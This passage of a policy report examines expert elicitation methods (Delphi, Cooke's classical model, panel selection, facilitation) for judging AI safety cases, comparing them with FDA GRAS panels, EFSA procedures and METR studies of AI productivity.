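A companion paper, *Reference case methods for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021), explains why they left so much open. It compared sixteen sets of guidelines and found full agreement on only a few points. The guidelines agreed that organisers should break a hard quantity into smaller, more observable ones, use five to ten experts, explain each expert's role, pilot the exercise, collect the reasons for each judgement, and combine the answers only after eliciting them. The three-person panel above is therefore too small by the guidelines' standard. For almost every other choice, the paper found little empirical evidence that one option works better than another.

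A developer's choice of Delphi over SHELF is therefore weak grounds for rejecting its exercise. A reviewer learns more by checking whether the developer fixed the protocol before seeing any answers, because a company that can choose between the agreed 61% and the averaged 67% after seeing both will prefer 67%.

### Cooke's classical model

All the methods so far could give a well-spoken expert with poor judgement as much influence as a good one. In the 1980s and 1990s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model, which tests the experts first. Organisers add seed questions from the experts' own field to the questions they care about. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

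For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in the four bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how far the actual results depart from those proportions. Write *p* for the expected proportions and *s* for the observed ones. The organisers calculate

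I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. They multiply it by twice the number of seed questions and look up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do at least this badly.

Suppose the panel answers ten seed questions. For C, one true answer falls in the bottom band, four in each of the two middle bands and one in the top. C scores 0.83, which is about as good as ten questions allow. B's ranges were far too narrow. Six true answers fall outside them, three below and three above, whereas a well-calibrated expert would miss about one in ten. B scores 0.0018, which means a well-calibrated expert would do this badly less than once in 500 attempts.

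An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the organisers find the span that covers every expert's answers and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then compare the expert's four bands with an even spread over the span. The formula is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where *rᵢ* is the share of the span that band *i* covers. If the span runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. The information score is the average over the questions.

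Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Organisers usually give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, which they may choose to give the combined panel the best possible score. Under this rule, experts maximise their expected weight over many questions by stating what they really believe.

The table applies the weights to the shutdown example. The information scores are also invented.

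| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Share of weight | Chance of 24 hours or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 6, 1 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 42% | 75% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 86% |
| C | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 57% | 40% |

The pooled probability falls from 67% with equal weights to 55% because B now gets almost no weight. B gave the narrowest ranges and has the highest information score, but this doesn't make up for B's poor calibration. Calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of hundreds, while information scores differ much less, so calibration usually determines which experts get the most weight.

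### Do performance weights work?

A fair test would compare the weighted panel's answers with what later happened. That is rarely possible, because people use elicitation when the answers are hard to get. Researchers have therefore had to test the panel on the same seed questions that set the experts' weights.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected to judging performance weights on the same questions that had set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked how well the panel predicted the missing answer. He found no convincing advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the panel's prediction for that same question.

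*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When Colson and Cooke used all the seed questions both to set and to judge the weights, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 32 studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, it still did better in 26, a result that would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

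Cooke invented the method that he and Colson were testing, but this matters less than usual because the data are open to reanalysis. Their measure of success matters more. They multiplied calibration by information, and on new questions the performance-weighted panels scored higher than the equal-weighted ones despite being less well calibrated. Their ranges were much narrower, which gave them roughly double the information. That may be a good trade when estimating a drug's likely cost-effectiveness. In a safety case, where an unpleasant surprise could be disastrous, a regulator might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges, and reporting both results takes almost no extra work.

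### Choosing the seeds

A sponsor who chooses the seed questions can use them to tilt the result, even though they appear to protect against a biased panel. If the developer in the shutdown example swaps four of the ten seeds for questions that B answers well, B's count becomes 1, 4, 4, 1 and B's calibration score rises from 0.0018 to 0.83. If the other scores stay the same, B now has just over half the weight, and the estimated chance of meeting the deadline rises from 55% to 71%, although no expert has changed their answers about the shutdown.

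The developer wouldn't need to know how B would do on each question. It could favour its own engineers by asking about its own infrastructure, or outside academics by asking about published research. It could also leak the answers, run the scoring with several sets of seeds and keep the best, or choose seeds that are all much easier than the real question, so that everyone seems well calibrated.

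A regulator could prevent most of this by writing the seed questions itself, or by drawing them at random from a pool that both sides have accepted. If the sponsor has already run the exercise, the reviewer can recalculate the result after dropping each seed in turn. Practitioners of the classical model do this routinely. If dropping a single seed changes the probability sharply, that probability deserves little weight.

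The seeds should also resemble the real question. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which experts projected how often bacteria would resist particular antibiotics. The ten seeds were resistance rates for the same kinds of bacteria and drugs in earlier years, for which data existed, so they tested nearly the same skill as the real question.

### Can AI experts be tested this way?

For some claims, regulators can test experts with seed questions, whose answers can be checked. They could ask experts to predict a new model's score on a test before anyone runs the test, the result of an unpublished trial, or how many of 500 harmful requests a model will refuse. For the shutdown claim, the best seed questions would ask how long earlier unannounced drills took, although the company would have to hand over the records and exclude from the panel anyone who had seen them. No comparable questions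 exist for catastrophes that have never happened.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), shows what such a test might reveal. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether AI was allowed. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't make them look productive by generating longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

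The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Outside experts' predictions were further off, even though they had detailed information about the study. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

The programmers were judging their own recent work, in a field they knew very well, and still got the direction wrong. Asking more experts would not have helped, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. But the programmers were estimating a single quantity in one setting. Becker and colleagues warned that their result didn't show AI to be useless elsewhere, and one wrong answer can't establish that an expert is badly calibrated.

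The answer also went out of date quickly. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first study, AI seemed to reduce the time tasks took by 18% (confidence interval: 38% reduction to 9% increase). For the newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4% (15% reduction to 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

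A newer design avoids that problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this measures the gain from one model to the next, not whether either group would have beaten people working without AI.

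Seed questions for AI experts therefore need to be replaced often. An expert who predicted the 2025 result correctly may have had good judgement or may simply underrate AI, and an expert who underrates AI would have done badly a year later.

### Twelve times faster, or twice?

Anthropic's staff provide a more recent example of how far self-assessments and measurements can diverge. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees voted with emoji on how much the company's most capable internal model helped them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, on average, they said it made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team then studying the company concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

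The two figures differ by a factor of six, but both could be roughly right because they measure different things. One is how quickly people feel they do their own tasks, and the other is how quickly the company's models get better. Suppose half of a research cycle is human work and half is waiting for training runs. If the human half becomes 12 times faster, the cycle takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.54 of the old time, so research goes only 1.8 times faster. People may also use AI for jobs they would previously have skipped because they weren't worth the effort.

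METR (2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times faster but producing output worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the programmer trial. METR recommends defining the quantity carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people rating themselves.

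Anthropic's polls fell well short of structured elicitation, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. An earlier staff survey that suggested a fourfold productivity gain had already drawn criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether someone who answered "four" or "twelve" worked the number out or went by feel.

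METR's estimate is better supported, but it also involves a good deal of judgement. Its main analysis used an index that combines many test scores, and found improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also gave weight to confidential evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted, and said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it. It acknowledges that its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is subjective.

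METR researchers disagree about how to interpret this kind of evidence. One of them, Kwa (2026), took Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, but some colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

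Some experts also underestimated the acceleration, the opposite of the error in the programmer trial. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A reviewer who had learned from the 2025 trial to mark down every claim about AI's usefulness would have made the same mistake. Reviewers therefore have no standard discount to apply to AI experts, which is a good reason to test them on current questions.

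### A forecast about biological risk

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, comes closer to the claims in a safety case. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the institute questioned 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The specialists' median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

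A few months before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, most of the specialists said they didn't expect a model to reach that level before 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already reached it.

In effect, the date was a seed question, and most of the panel got it wrong by years. But the miss is weaker evidence against the 1.5%, because predicting when a model will pass a test requires a feel for the pace of AI, while judging what attackers would do with such a model requires knowledge of laboratories, pathogens and people who want to cause harm. A good virologist could easily have that knowledge without a feel for the pace of AI. Nobody can check the 1.5% in the same way, because such epidemics are too rare. A regulator could use the panel's record on test results to decide whose forecast of the next model's scores to trust, but that record would be a poor guide to who is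 right about the epidemic.

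## Who chooses the experts

A sponsor can change the result of an elicitation by choosing whom to invite. Suppose twenty experts are all qualified to estimate the yearly risk of some disaster, and all would answer honestly. They disagree widely, as people often do about rare events. Their estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (log10), centred on a risk of 1 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1, which is a factor of ten. About two-thirds of the experts therefore put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

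Suppose the sponsor needs a panel of five from twenty experts, whose average estimate of the risk is 1 in 10,000. If it knows everyone's views and picks the five lowest estimates, the panel's average will typically be 1.2 steps below the average for all twenty, where each step is a factor of ten. The risk then looks about 16 times lower (10^1.2 ≈ 16), at roughly 1 in 160,000.

Few sponsors know experts' views that well, but they can guess them from an expert's papers, past consulting work or an informal phone call. If these guesses correlate at only 0.5 with the experts' real views, the shift halves to 0.6 steps, which still makes the risk look four times lower.

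These figures assume that the guesses and the real views both follow bell curves, that the organisers average the estimates on the log scale, and that the experts don't change one another's minds. The shift also depends on how much the experts disagree. With a standard deviation of 0.5, even a sponsor who knew everyone's views could make the risk look only four times lower. Selection has a larger effect when the organisers average the probabilities themselves, as in a linear pool, because the few highest estimates dominate the average for all twenty experts and the sponsor has left them out. If the experts' views are spaced as is typical for a bell curve, the gap grows to about 80-fold.

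Selection also makes the panel look more united than the field. The highest of the five chosen estimates is typically about 13 times the lowest, but across all twenty experts the ratio is over 5,000. A reviewer who sees only the panel sees five well-qualified people who roughly agree. Seed questions might not reveal the problem either, since all twenty experts could be equally well calibrated.

### How a GRAS panel works

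American food companies have chosen their own safety experts for decades, and researchers have tallied their choices. In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval before using a new food additive, but it exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) explains that companies have since been able to decide for themselves that a substance meets this standard and start selling it without informing the FDA.

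Notifying the FDA is voluntary because the law exempts these substances from approval, and the agency's rules allow a company to submit its conclusion and reasons but do not require it. The FDA proposed this notification procedure in 1997 and completed it in 2016. If the agency is satisfied, it replies that it has "no questions"; otherwise, it replies that the company has not given a sufficient basis for its conclusion.

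A company that wants expert backing can convene a GRAS (Generally Recognized as Safe) panel, directly or through a consultant or lawyer, and generally pays the members a fee. FDA's *Best Practices for Convening a GRAS Panel* (2022) describes the panel as a "representative sample" of the scientific community. The panel's opinion that an ingredient is safe is only evidence that most scientists with similar training would agree, and does not by itself make the ingredient GRAS.

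The FDA thinks most companies don't need a panel, because published studies or the findings of an authoritative body often show that scientists already agree. If qualified experts genuinely disagree, even a well-constructed panel can't show general acceptance. Panels are most useful between these extremes, for example when several safety studies exist but nobody has reviewed them together.

The agency recommends that the members cover at least the ingredient's identity (usually a matter for chemists or microbiologists), its toxicology, and exposure (how much of it people will consume). A panel reviewing an ingredient for infant formula also needs a specialist in children's nutrition. Leaving out a necessary discipline can undermine the panel's judgement even if every member is excellent. The agency also generally prefers a new panel for each ingredient, because a standing panel may develop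 a group outlook that other scientists don't share.

The FDA separates conflicts of interest from what it calls appearance issues. Conflicts are mainly financial, such as owning shares in the company, consulting for it or taking its research money. Appearance issues include having worked for the company in the past year, strongly advocating a position on the scientific question, and having produced a key part of the safety evidence. The FDA considers both similarly important, since either can make a panel unrepresentative.

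Employees of the company should generally stay off the panel. If an employee has essential knowledge, the company could let them supply facts without joining the deliberations, or take part in them without contributing an opinion to the report. If a member is strongly associated with one viewpoint, the company can add someone who holds another. The FDA accepts paid panellists as long as their fee doesn't depend on their conclusion.

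This advice is sensible but not binding. The FDA sets no limit on financial interests and lets each organiser decide when to waive its own rules. When the agency allows someone with a conflict to join one of its own advisory committees, it discloses the waiver. A food company usually has no public process for disclosing waivers. Panellists who receive a fixed fee also still have a reason to please the company, because they may hope to be invited again.

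### Ten people on 225 panels

Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined who had decided that each additive was safe in the 451 GRAS ("generally recognized as safe") notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. The manufacturer's employees made 22% of the determinations, employees of a consulting firm it had chosen made 13%, and panels that the manufacturer or its consultants had selected made 64%. No company used a standing panel selected by a third party, the arrangement that Neltner and colleagues thought least likely to involve a conflict of interest.

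The 290 panels had 3.5 members on average. Of the 216 people who served, ten held 433 of the 1,004 seats. 225 panels (78%) included at least one of the ten, and one emeritus professor sat on 128. All ten described themselves as consultants, and five also gave academic positions.

Neltner and colleagues called financial conflicts of interest "ubiquitous", largely because they defined being chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants as a source of conflict. They did not examine whether any particular decision was biased or wrong, and they acknowledged that someone with a conflict may still act with great integrity. They also had little information about conflicts other than employment. Pew researchers co-wrote the study, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). Pew had its own position on the subject and sent the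 FDA a draft of possible guidance that September.

The industry's defenders thought the criticism unfair. One of them, in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, described the panels as impartial and independent, and said critics "should be pleased" that such a distinguished toxicologist, a former editor-in-chief of a respected journal, took part in so many of them.

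This is a good answer to doubts about the professor's competence, and Neltner and colleagues accept that people who serve often may know the safety criteria better. But if panels are meant to sample the scientific community, putting the same person on 128 of them adds only one person's opinion. Neltner and colleagues doubted that companies had run out of candidates, pointing to 1,200 certified food scientists. This is weak evidence, because a certified food scientist may not be a toxicologist. The data also cannot show whether companies kept inviting the professor for his skill or because he tended to agree with them.

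The study covered only determinations that companies had chosen to disclose. Neltner and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturers had cleared about 1,000 further additives without notifying the FDA. They found only one occasion between 1997 and 2012 when the agency looked for an undisclosed determination. After reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people drinking caffeinated alcohol, it asked four companies whether they had concluded that this use of caffeine was GRAS, and none had made a determination.

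In *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), two of the researchers and a new colleague later reported that conflicts of interest persisted.

### GRAS reform in 2026

On 10 August 2026 HHS, the US health department, announced a rule that would require companies to notify the FDA whenever they conclude that a use of a substance is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). The formal proposal, FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), appeared the next day and is open for comment until 9 December. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), companies would have one year to use a simpler route for substances they already sell. The FDA would consider a company's failure to notify when choosing which substances to review.

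Officials confirmed at a webinar in October that the rule would not require companies to wait for approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Companies would still reach their own conclusions (Food Ingredients First, 2026), so they could presumably still rely on experts they had picked themselves.

CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, called the proposal an important step but said it lacked clear enforcement and left a major gap for the thousands of chemicals already in food. It wanted New York's governor to sign a state bill that would make companies disclose their safety data. Nutritional Outlook (2026) reports a trade association's worries about tight deadlines, conflicting state laws and whether the FDA has enough staff. A separate Senate bill would also require notification. Wiley Rein's *Reforming GRAS* (2025)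 explains that this bill would stop companies from bringing new ingredients to market on their own unreported conclusions.

Compulsory notification would let researchers repeat the 2013 count without depending on what companies choose to disclose. It would also make it easier to see whether companies keep choosing the same few experts, although the FDA would still need a reason to act and the staff to do it.

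### What health regulators ask about recruitment

NICE and PBAC also let the company choose its experts, but they ask how it chose them. In its template for company submissions, NICE asks for the selection criteria, the number of experts approached, the number who took part, and each expert's declaration of potential conflicts of interest.

PBAC asks for much the same in its guidelines, but goes further on representativeness and payment. It prefers a random or comprehensive set of the clinicians likely to prescribe the medicine, or the relevant specialist group. The company should consider whether refusals might make the sample less representative. PBAC also asks for signed statements describing the experts' conflicts of interest and any contract with the company, including the payment offered.

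A reviewer needs to know how many experts refused, because five answers from five invitations mean something different from five answers from fifty. But a careful sponsor can select experts before inviting anyone. In the example of the twenty experts, it could invite only the five it wanted and, if all five accepted, report a perfect response rate. To catch this, a reviewer has to know who else met the criteria. PBAC's preference for a random or comprehensive set of experts comes closer to solving the problem than a count of invitations and refusals.

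Bojke and colleagues, who developed the Medical Research Council protocol, list careful selection of experts among the methods of reducing bias that have consistent support. They found conflicting evidence on warning experts about bias and training them to avoid it. A reviewer should therefore not be too reassured when a sponsor says that its hand-picked panel received bias training.

Complete independence is rare even among people who study elicitation. Two of the protocol's authors declared private consulting work, in one case for AstraZeneca, and said it was unrelated to the project. Declaring an interest lets readers judge it for themselves but doesn't remove it.

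EFSA has more control because it appoints its own experts. It renews its scientific panels every five years through an open call, with the next due in 2029. Each panel has between 11 and 21 members. Experts must submit detailed declarations of interest, which EFSA publishes, and keep them up to date. EFSA also pays the experts for preparing and attending meetings, so their fees don't come from the company whose product they assess.

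This arrangement prevents a company with a product under review from tilting the panel towards approval by choosing the most reassuring experts itself, which is the main danger when sponsors choose. EFSA could still have preferences of its own, and an open call only attracts people willing to give up 10 to 20 working days a year, or more if they join a working group.

### Employees, contractors and outsiders in AI

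An AI developer can use its own employees, contractors or outside specialists as experts. Employees are usually the easiest to reach. Anthropic, for example, surveyed 16 of its own staff about a model's research ability. In the shutdown example, employees are the best-informed candidates but may also have the most to lose. Under the FDA's advice on GRAS panels, they would not be able to vote.

The FDA's alternative would work well for much of what employees know. The head of security could explain the shutdown procedure, answer the panel's questions and then leave before anyone gives an estimate. It would work less well for employees' judgements, such as a sense that the executives would hesitate. A third party could collect these estimates without telling the company who said what. Former employees could help too, although some still own shares and others may have left on bad terms.

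Contractors have less to lose than employees if one developer dislikes their answer, but they may want more work. There are only a few frontier developers, so a specialist consultant who upsets one could lose a large part of the market. Neltner and colleagues identified the same incentive for GRAS panellists, who could hope to be selected for more panels. The fee for a single exercise doesn't show the size of this incentive, so a reviewer would also want to know how much of the contractor's income came from AI developers over the past few years.

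Outside specialists may have no financial tie, but they often know less about the system, and the developer may control what they see. An outside evaluator can also have an interest in staying on good terms with the company that grants it access. Many AI specialists have taken strong public positions on the risk, which the FDA would class as an appearance issue. Excluding everyone with a known opinion would leave out many of the people who have thought hardest about the question. It seems better to include experts with opposing views and declare those views.

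The FDA also advises food companies to give a panel as little confidential information as possible, except anything that might raise a safety concern. If the panel's conclusion depends on trade secrets, nobody can claim that the wider scientific community would have reached it from public evidence. A panel on frontier AI will often need confidential incident logs and test results, so its view can't stand in for the field's in the same way. Experts who haven't seen that evidence can't easily say whether they would have agreed, which makes the choice of panel members even more important.

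### How METR's own staff answered

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the organisation's own staff reported the smallest gains from AI, which shows how much an answer can depend on who gives it. People at startups, and people who used AI more or had more experience with it, tended to report larger gains. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. METR found many of them through the software site GitHub, academic directories, social media and its employees' professional contacts.

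METR suggests four possible reasons for its staff's low answers. Knowing about the programmer trial may have led them to correct their estimates towards the truth, or to overcorrect. Their work may also differ from other people's, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR weakly favours the view that its staff were more accurate, but the survey can't confirm this because nobody measured the respondents' real output.

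A developer could use these differences to get the answer it wants, even from a panel that is independent of the company. If it wanted to argue that its models had not yet greatly accelerated AI research, it could ask METR's employees. They would look like an excellent panel because they study this subject professionally and don't work for a developer, but they would also be likely to give the lowest estimates. If the developer instead wanted to impress investors, it could ask enthusiastic startup founders.

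The survey also had a recruitment problem that a reviewer should recognise. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. About 70% of participants were paid, with an average payment of $200. METR says openly that the results may suffer from significant selection bias, which lets readers discount the figures. Readers could not have identified this problem from the headline number of 349 respondents alone.

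### Taking the choice away from the sponsor

The table shows the typical effect of possible remedies on a panel of five, using the example of the twenty experts and the same assumptions as before.

| How the panel is formed | How much lower the risk looks |
|---|---|
| Sponsor knows everyone's views and picks all five | 16 times |
| Sponsor guesses (correlation 0.5) and picks all five | 4 times |
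| Sponsor knows everyone's views and picks two; the other three are random | 3.5 times |
| Random draw from all twenty | No change on average |
| Random draw after the ten most worried experts refuse | 6 times |

Publishing the selection criteria in advance would stop a sponsor from inventing a reason to exclude an inconvenient person. It would not prevent the 16-fold shift, because all twenty experts in the example are qualified. But a reviewer could use the criteria to list everyone eligible and ask why the sponsor invited these five. The criteria therefore need to be specific enough for two people to draw up roughly the same list, and "leading experts in AI safety" is too vague for that.

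The sponsor has less control over the choice of experts when others nominate them. A regulator might ask universities, professional societies or known critics of the company to propose names. But if the sponsor can still fill two of the five seats, it keeps considerable influence, as the table shows. Nominators also tend to suggest people they know, so the same small group can keep being chosen even without any company's involvement. Asking several groups that disagree with one another would reduce this problem.

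Random selection removes bias in the choice of experts but adds random error. A random panel of five from the twenty experts would typically miss the full group's average by a factor of about 2.4, and a panel of ten by about 1.7. A random panel might also include no one who understands cyberattacks or the company's infrastructure. The organisers can avoid this by drawing at random from each discipline separately, if each has enough qualified people.

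Random selection would be easier if the regulator kept a roster of experts. It could recruit them through an open call, as EFSA does, check their interests once a year and draw a new panel for each safety case. Neltner and colleagues favoured a standing panel chosen by a third party because it would weaken the company's influence, while the FDA worried that standing panels develop their own outlook. Drawing changing panels from a standing roster would address both concerns.

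It matters who keeps the roster of experts. The US flavour industry's trade association has long sponsored a standing panel that judges whether flavourings are "generally recognised as safe" (GRAS). Neltner and colleagues report that the FDA has monitored the panel's decisions on more than 2,700 flavourings since 1963 but does not review them. If AI developers jointly funded and managed a roster, each developer would have less control over its own case, but the industry would still be choosing the experts who judge it.

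Refusals could undo much of this work. If the ten most worried experts will not sign the developer's confidentiality agreement, a random draw from the remaining ten still makes the risk look about six times lower. The regulator could reduce refusals by writing the agreement itself, paying for the experts' time and letting them speak publicly about anything that isn't secret. It should also ask those who refuse why, and invite them to give a rough estimate based on public information. If their estimates are much higher than the panel's, the reviewer will know that their absence affected the panel's estimate.

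## Who runs the elicitation

Even a panel drawn at random can give a biased estimate, because someone still has to choose what the experts read, lead their discussion and write down what the group thinks. The facilitator does much of this work. A facilitator who works for the sponsor can shift the result through choices that each look reasonable, and may not notice doing it.

### What a facilitator can change

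Suppose the developer in the shutdown example appoints one of its own managers as facilitator. The manager's dossier describes six successful drills in detail but mentions the weekend incident, when the executives took two days to agree, in only one line of an appendix. Nothing in the dossier is false, but an expert who skims it will think the drills are typical.

Discussion may not fix this, because groups mostly talk about what everyone already knows. In *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of groups whose members each held some facts the others lacked. These groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. If only expert C remembers how long the executives took, the others may never hear of it unless the facilitator asks each person what they know that the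 rest might not.

The facilitator also decides who speaks first and how much each expert learns about the others' answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and let them revise their answers several times. When the students could see one another's estimates, their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

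An expert who disagrees with everyone else may give way. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about 37% of the time, but made only a quarter as many errors when one other person answered correctly. A facilitator who knows from the private answers that two experts are worried can let them speak one after the other, or can have experts who aren't worried speak for an hour between them.

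Even if a dissenter holds firm, the facilitator decides how much the group's answer reflects the dissent. The panel in the shutdown example agreed on a median of 18 hours, with quartiles of 9 and 36. Suppose the facilitator had taken C's doubts more seriously and proposed quartiles of 6 and 54 around the same median. With a lognormal curve, the chance of meeting the 24-hour deadline would fall only from 61% to 57%, a difference few people would argue over. But the chance that the shutdown takes more than a week would rise from 1.5% to 8.5%. By asking "shall we say 9 to 36?" late in the afternoon, the facilitator removes most of the estimated risk of a very long delay. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods can produce artificially narrow ranges for this reason.

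The facilitator can also influence the result by choosing when to end the meeting. Suppose the panel's estimate varies during the day around an average of 61%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the facilitator can close the meeting at any of four breaks. If the estimate at each break is independent of the others, a facilitator who timed the ending as well as possible to get a high figure would report about 69% on average. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a discussion feels finished when the answer looks sensible, and an employee of the developer may find higher figures more sensible.

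Finally, the facilitator puts the group's view into words. EFSA suggests that facilitators may find it useful to imagine themselves as the impartial observer whose view the group is trying to describe. This is good advice for someone with no stake in the answer, but a manager at the developer who follows it could easily mistake their own view for the group's.

The size of these effects in real elicitations is uncertain. The experiments above used students and simple tasks, and studies that compare a sponsor's facilitator with a neutral one are hard to find. EFSA noted in 2014 that nobody had published evidence on how well the Sheffield method performs, partly because it uses no seed questions.

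Discussion can also make estimates more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, which they answered alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. Banning discussion to limit the facilitator's influence would therefore give up a possible gain in accuracy.

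A cheaper precaution is to give the facilitator less freedom. Soares and colleagues describe a study of hospital admissions for bronchiolitis, a lung infection, that used the IDEA protocol and gave its online workshop facilitators a standard script. Because IDEA ends with experts answering privately and a formula combining their answers, the facilitator can't word the group's view or wait for a convenient moment to stop, but whoever writes the script can still favour one side.

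### How EFSA divides the work

EFSA's guidance splits an elicitation among three groups.

| Group | What it does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group | Builds the risk model, reviews the existing evidence and decides which quantities need experts | A background report, the reasons for an elicitation and proposed members for the Steering Group |
| Steering Group | Words the question, chooses the experts and the method, and proposes the facilitator | A written protocol with the question, the panel and its substitutes, the method and a timetable |
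| Elicitation Group | Invites and trains the experts, and runs the sessions | A report of the results, and confidential feedback for each expert |

The work needs approval twice. The chair of the responsible scientific panel and the head of the EFSA unit must accept the Working Group's case before the Steering Group starts. EFSA then evaluates the protocol before anyone questions an expert, and may ask outsiders to review it. Afterwards, the Working Group decides how to use the results. EFSA sees this as the main advantage of a separate Steering Group, because people who did not run the exercise can judge it more independently.

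The guidance works through an invented case about a bacterium found in imported food. The Steering Group has one specialist on the bacterium, one staff member trained in elicitation and two administrators, and the facilitator joins them later. The project has four months.

EFSA's groups overlap. The facilitator sits on the Steering Group and helps to finish the protocol, and the Steering Group can be a subset of the Working Group if it has the right skills. When a question is contentious, EFSA strongly recommends a neutral outside facilitator and says the Elicitation Group should be independent of all the parties.

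EFSA advises organisers to revise the selection of experts if they know of hidden conflicts that might lead experts to answer strategically. EFSA has no product to sell, so it can use this rule to remove people with an agenda. Letting a sponsor apply the same rule would be risky, because a developer could use it to remove a critic.

The Working Group also decides which quantities go to experts. Its members give each quantity a rough best estimate and a margin of error. They then move one quantity at a time from the bottom of its margin to the top and see how far the final answer changes. The quantities that change it most get a full elicitation, and the others keep their rough estimates.

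The same method works for the three claims that Barrett and colleagues combined to get a probability of 0.43. The margins here are invented.

| Claim | Estimate and margin | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the attack in time | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.29 to 0.58 |
| It revises its safety case | 0.9 ± 0.05 | 0.41 to 0.46 |
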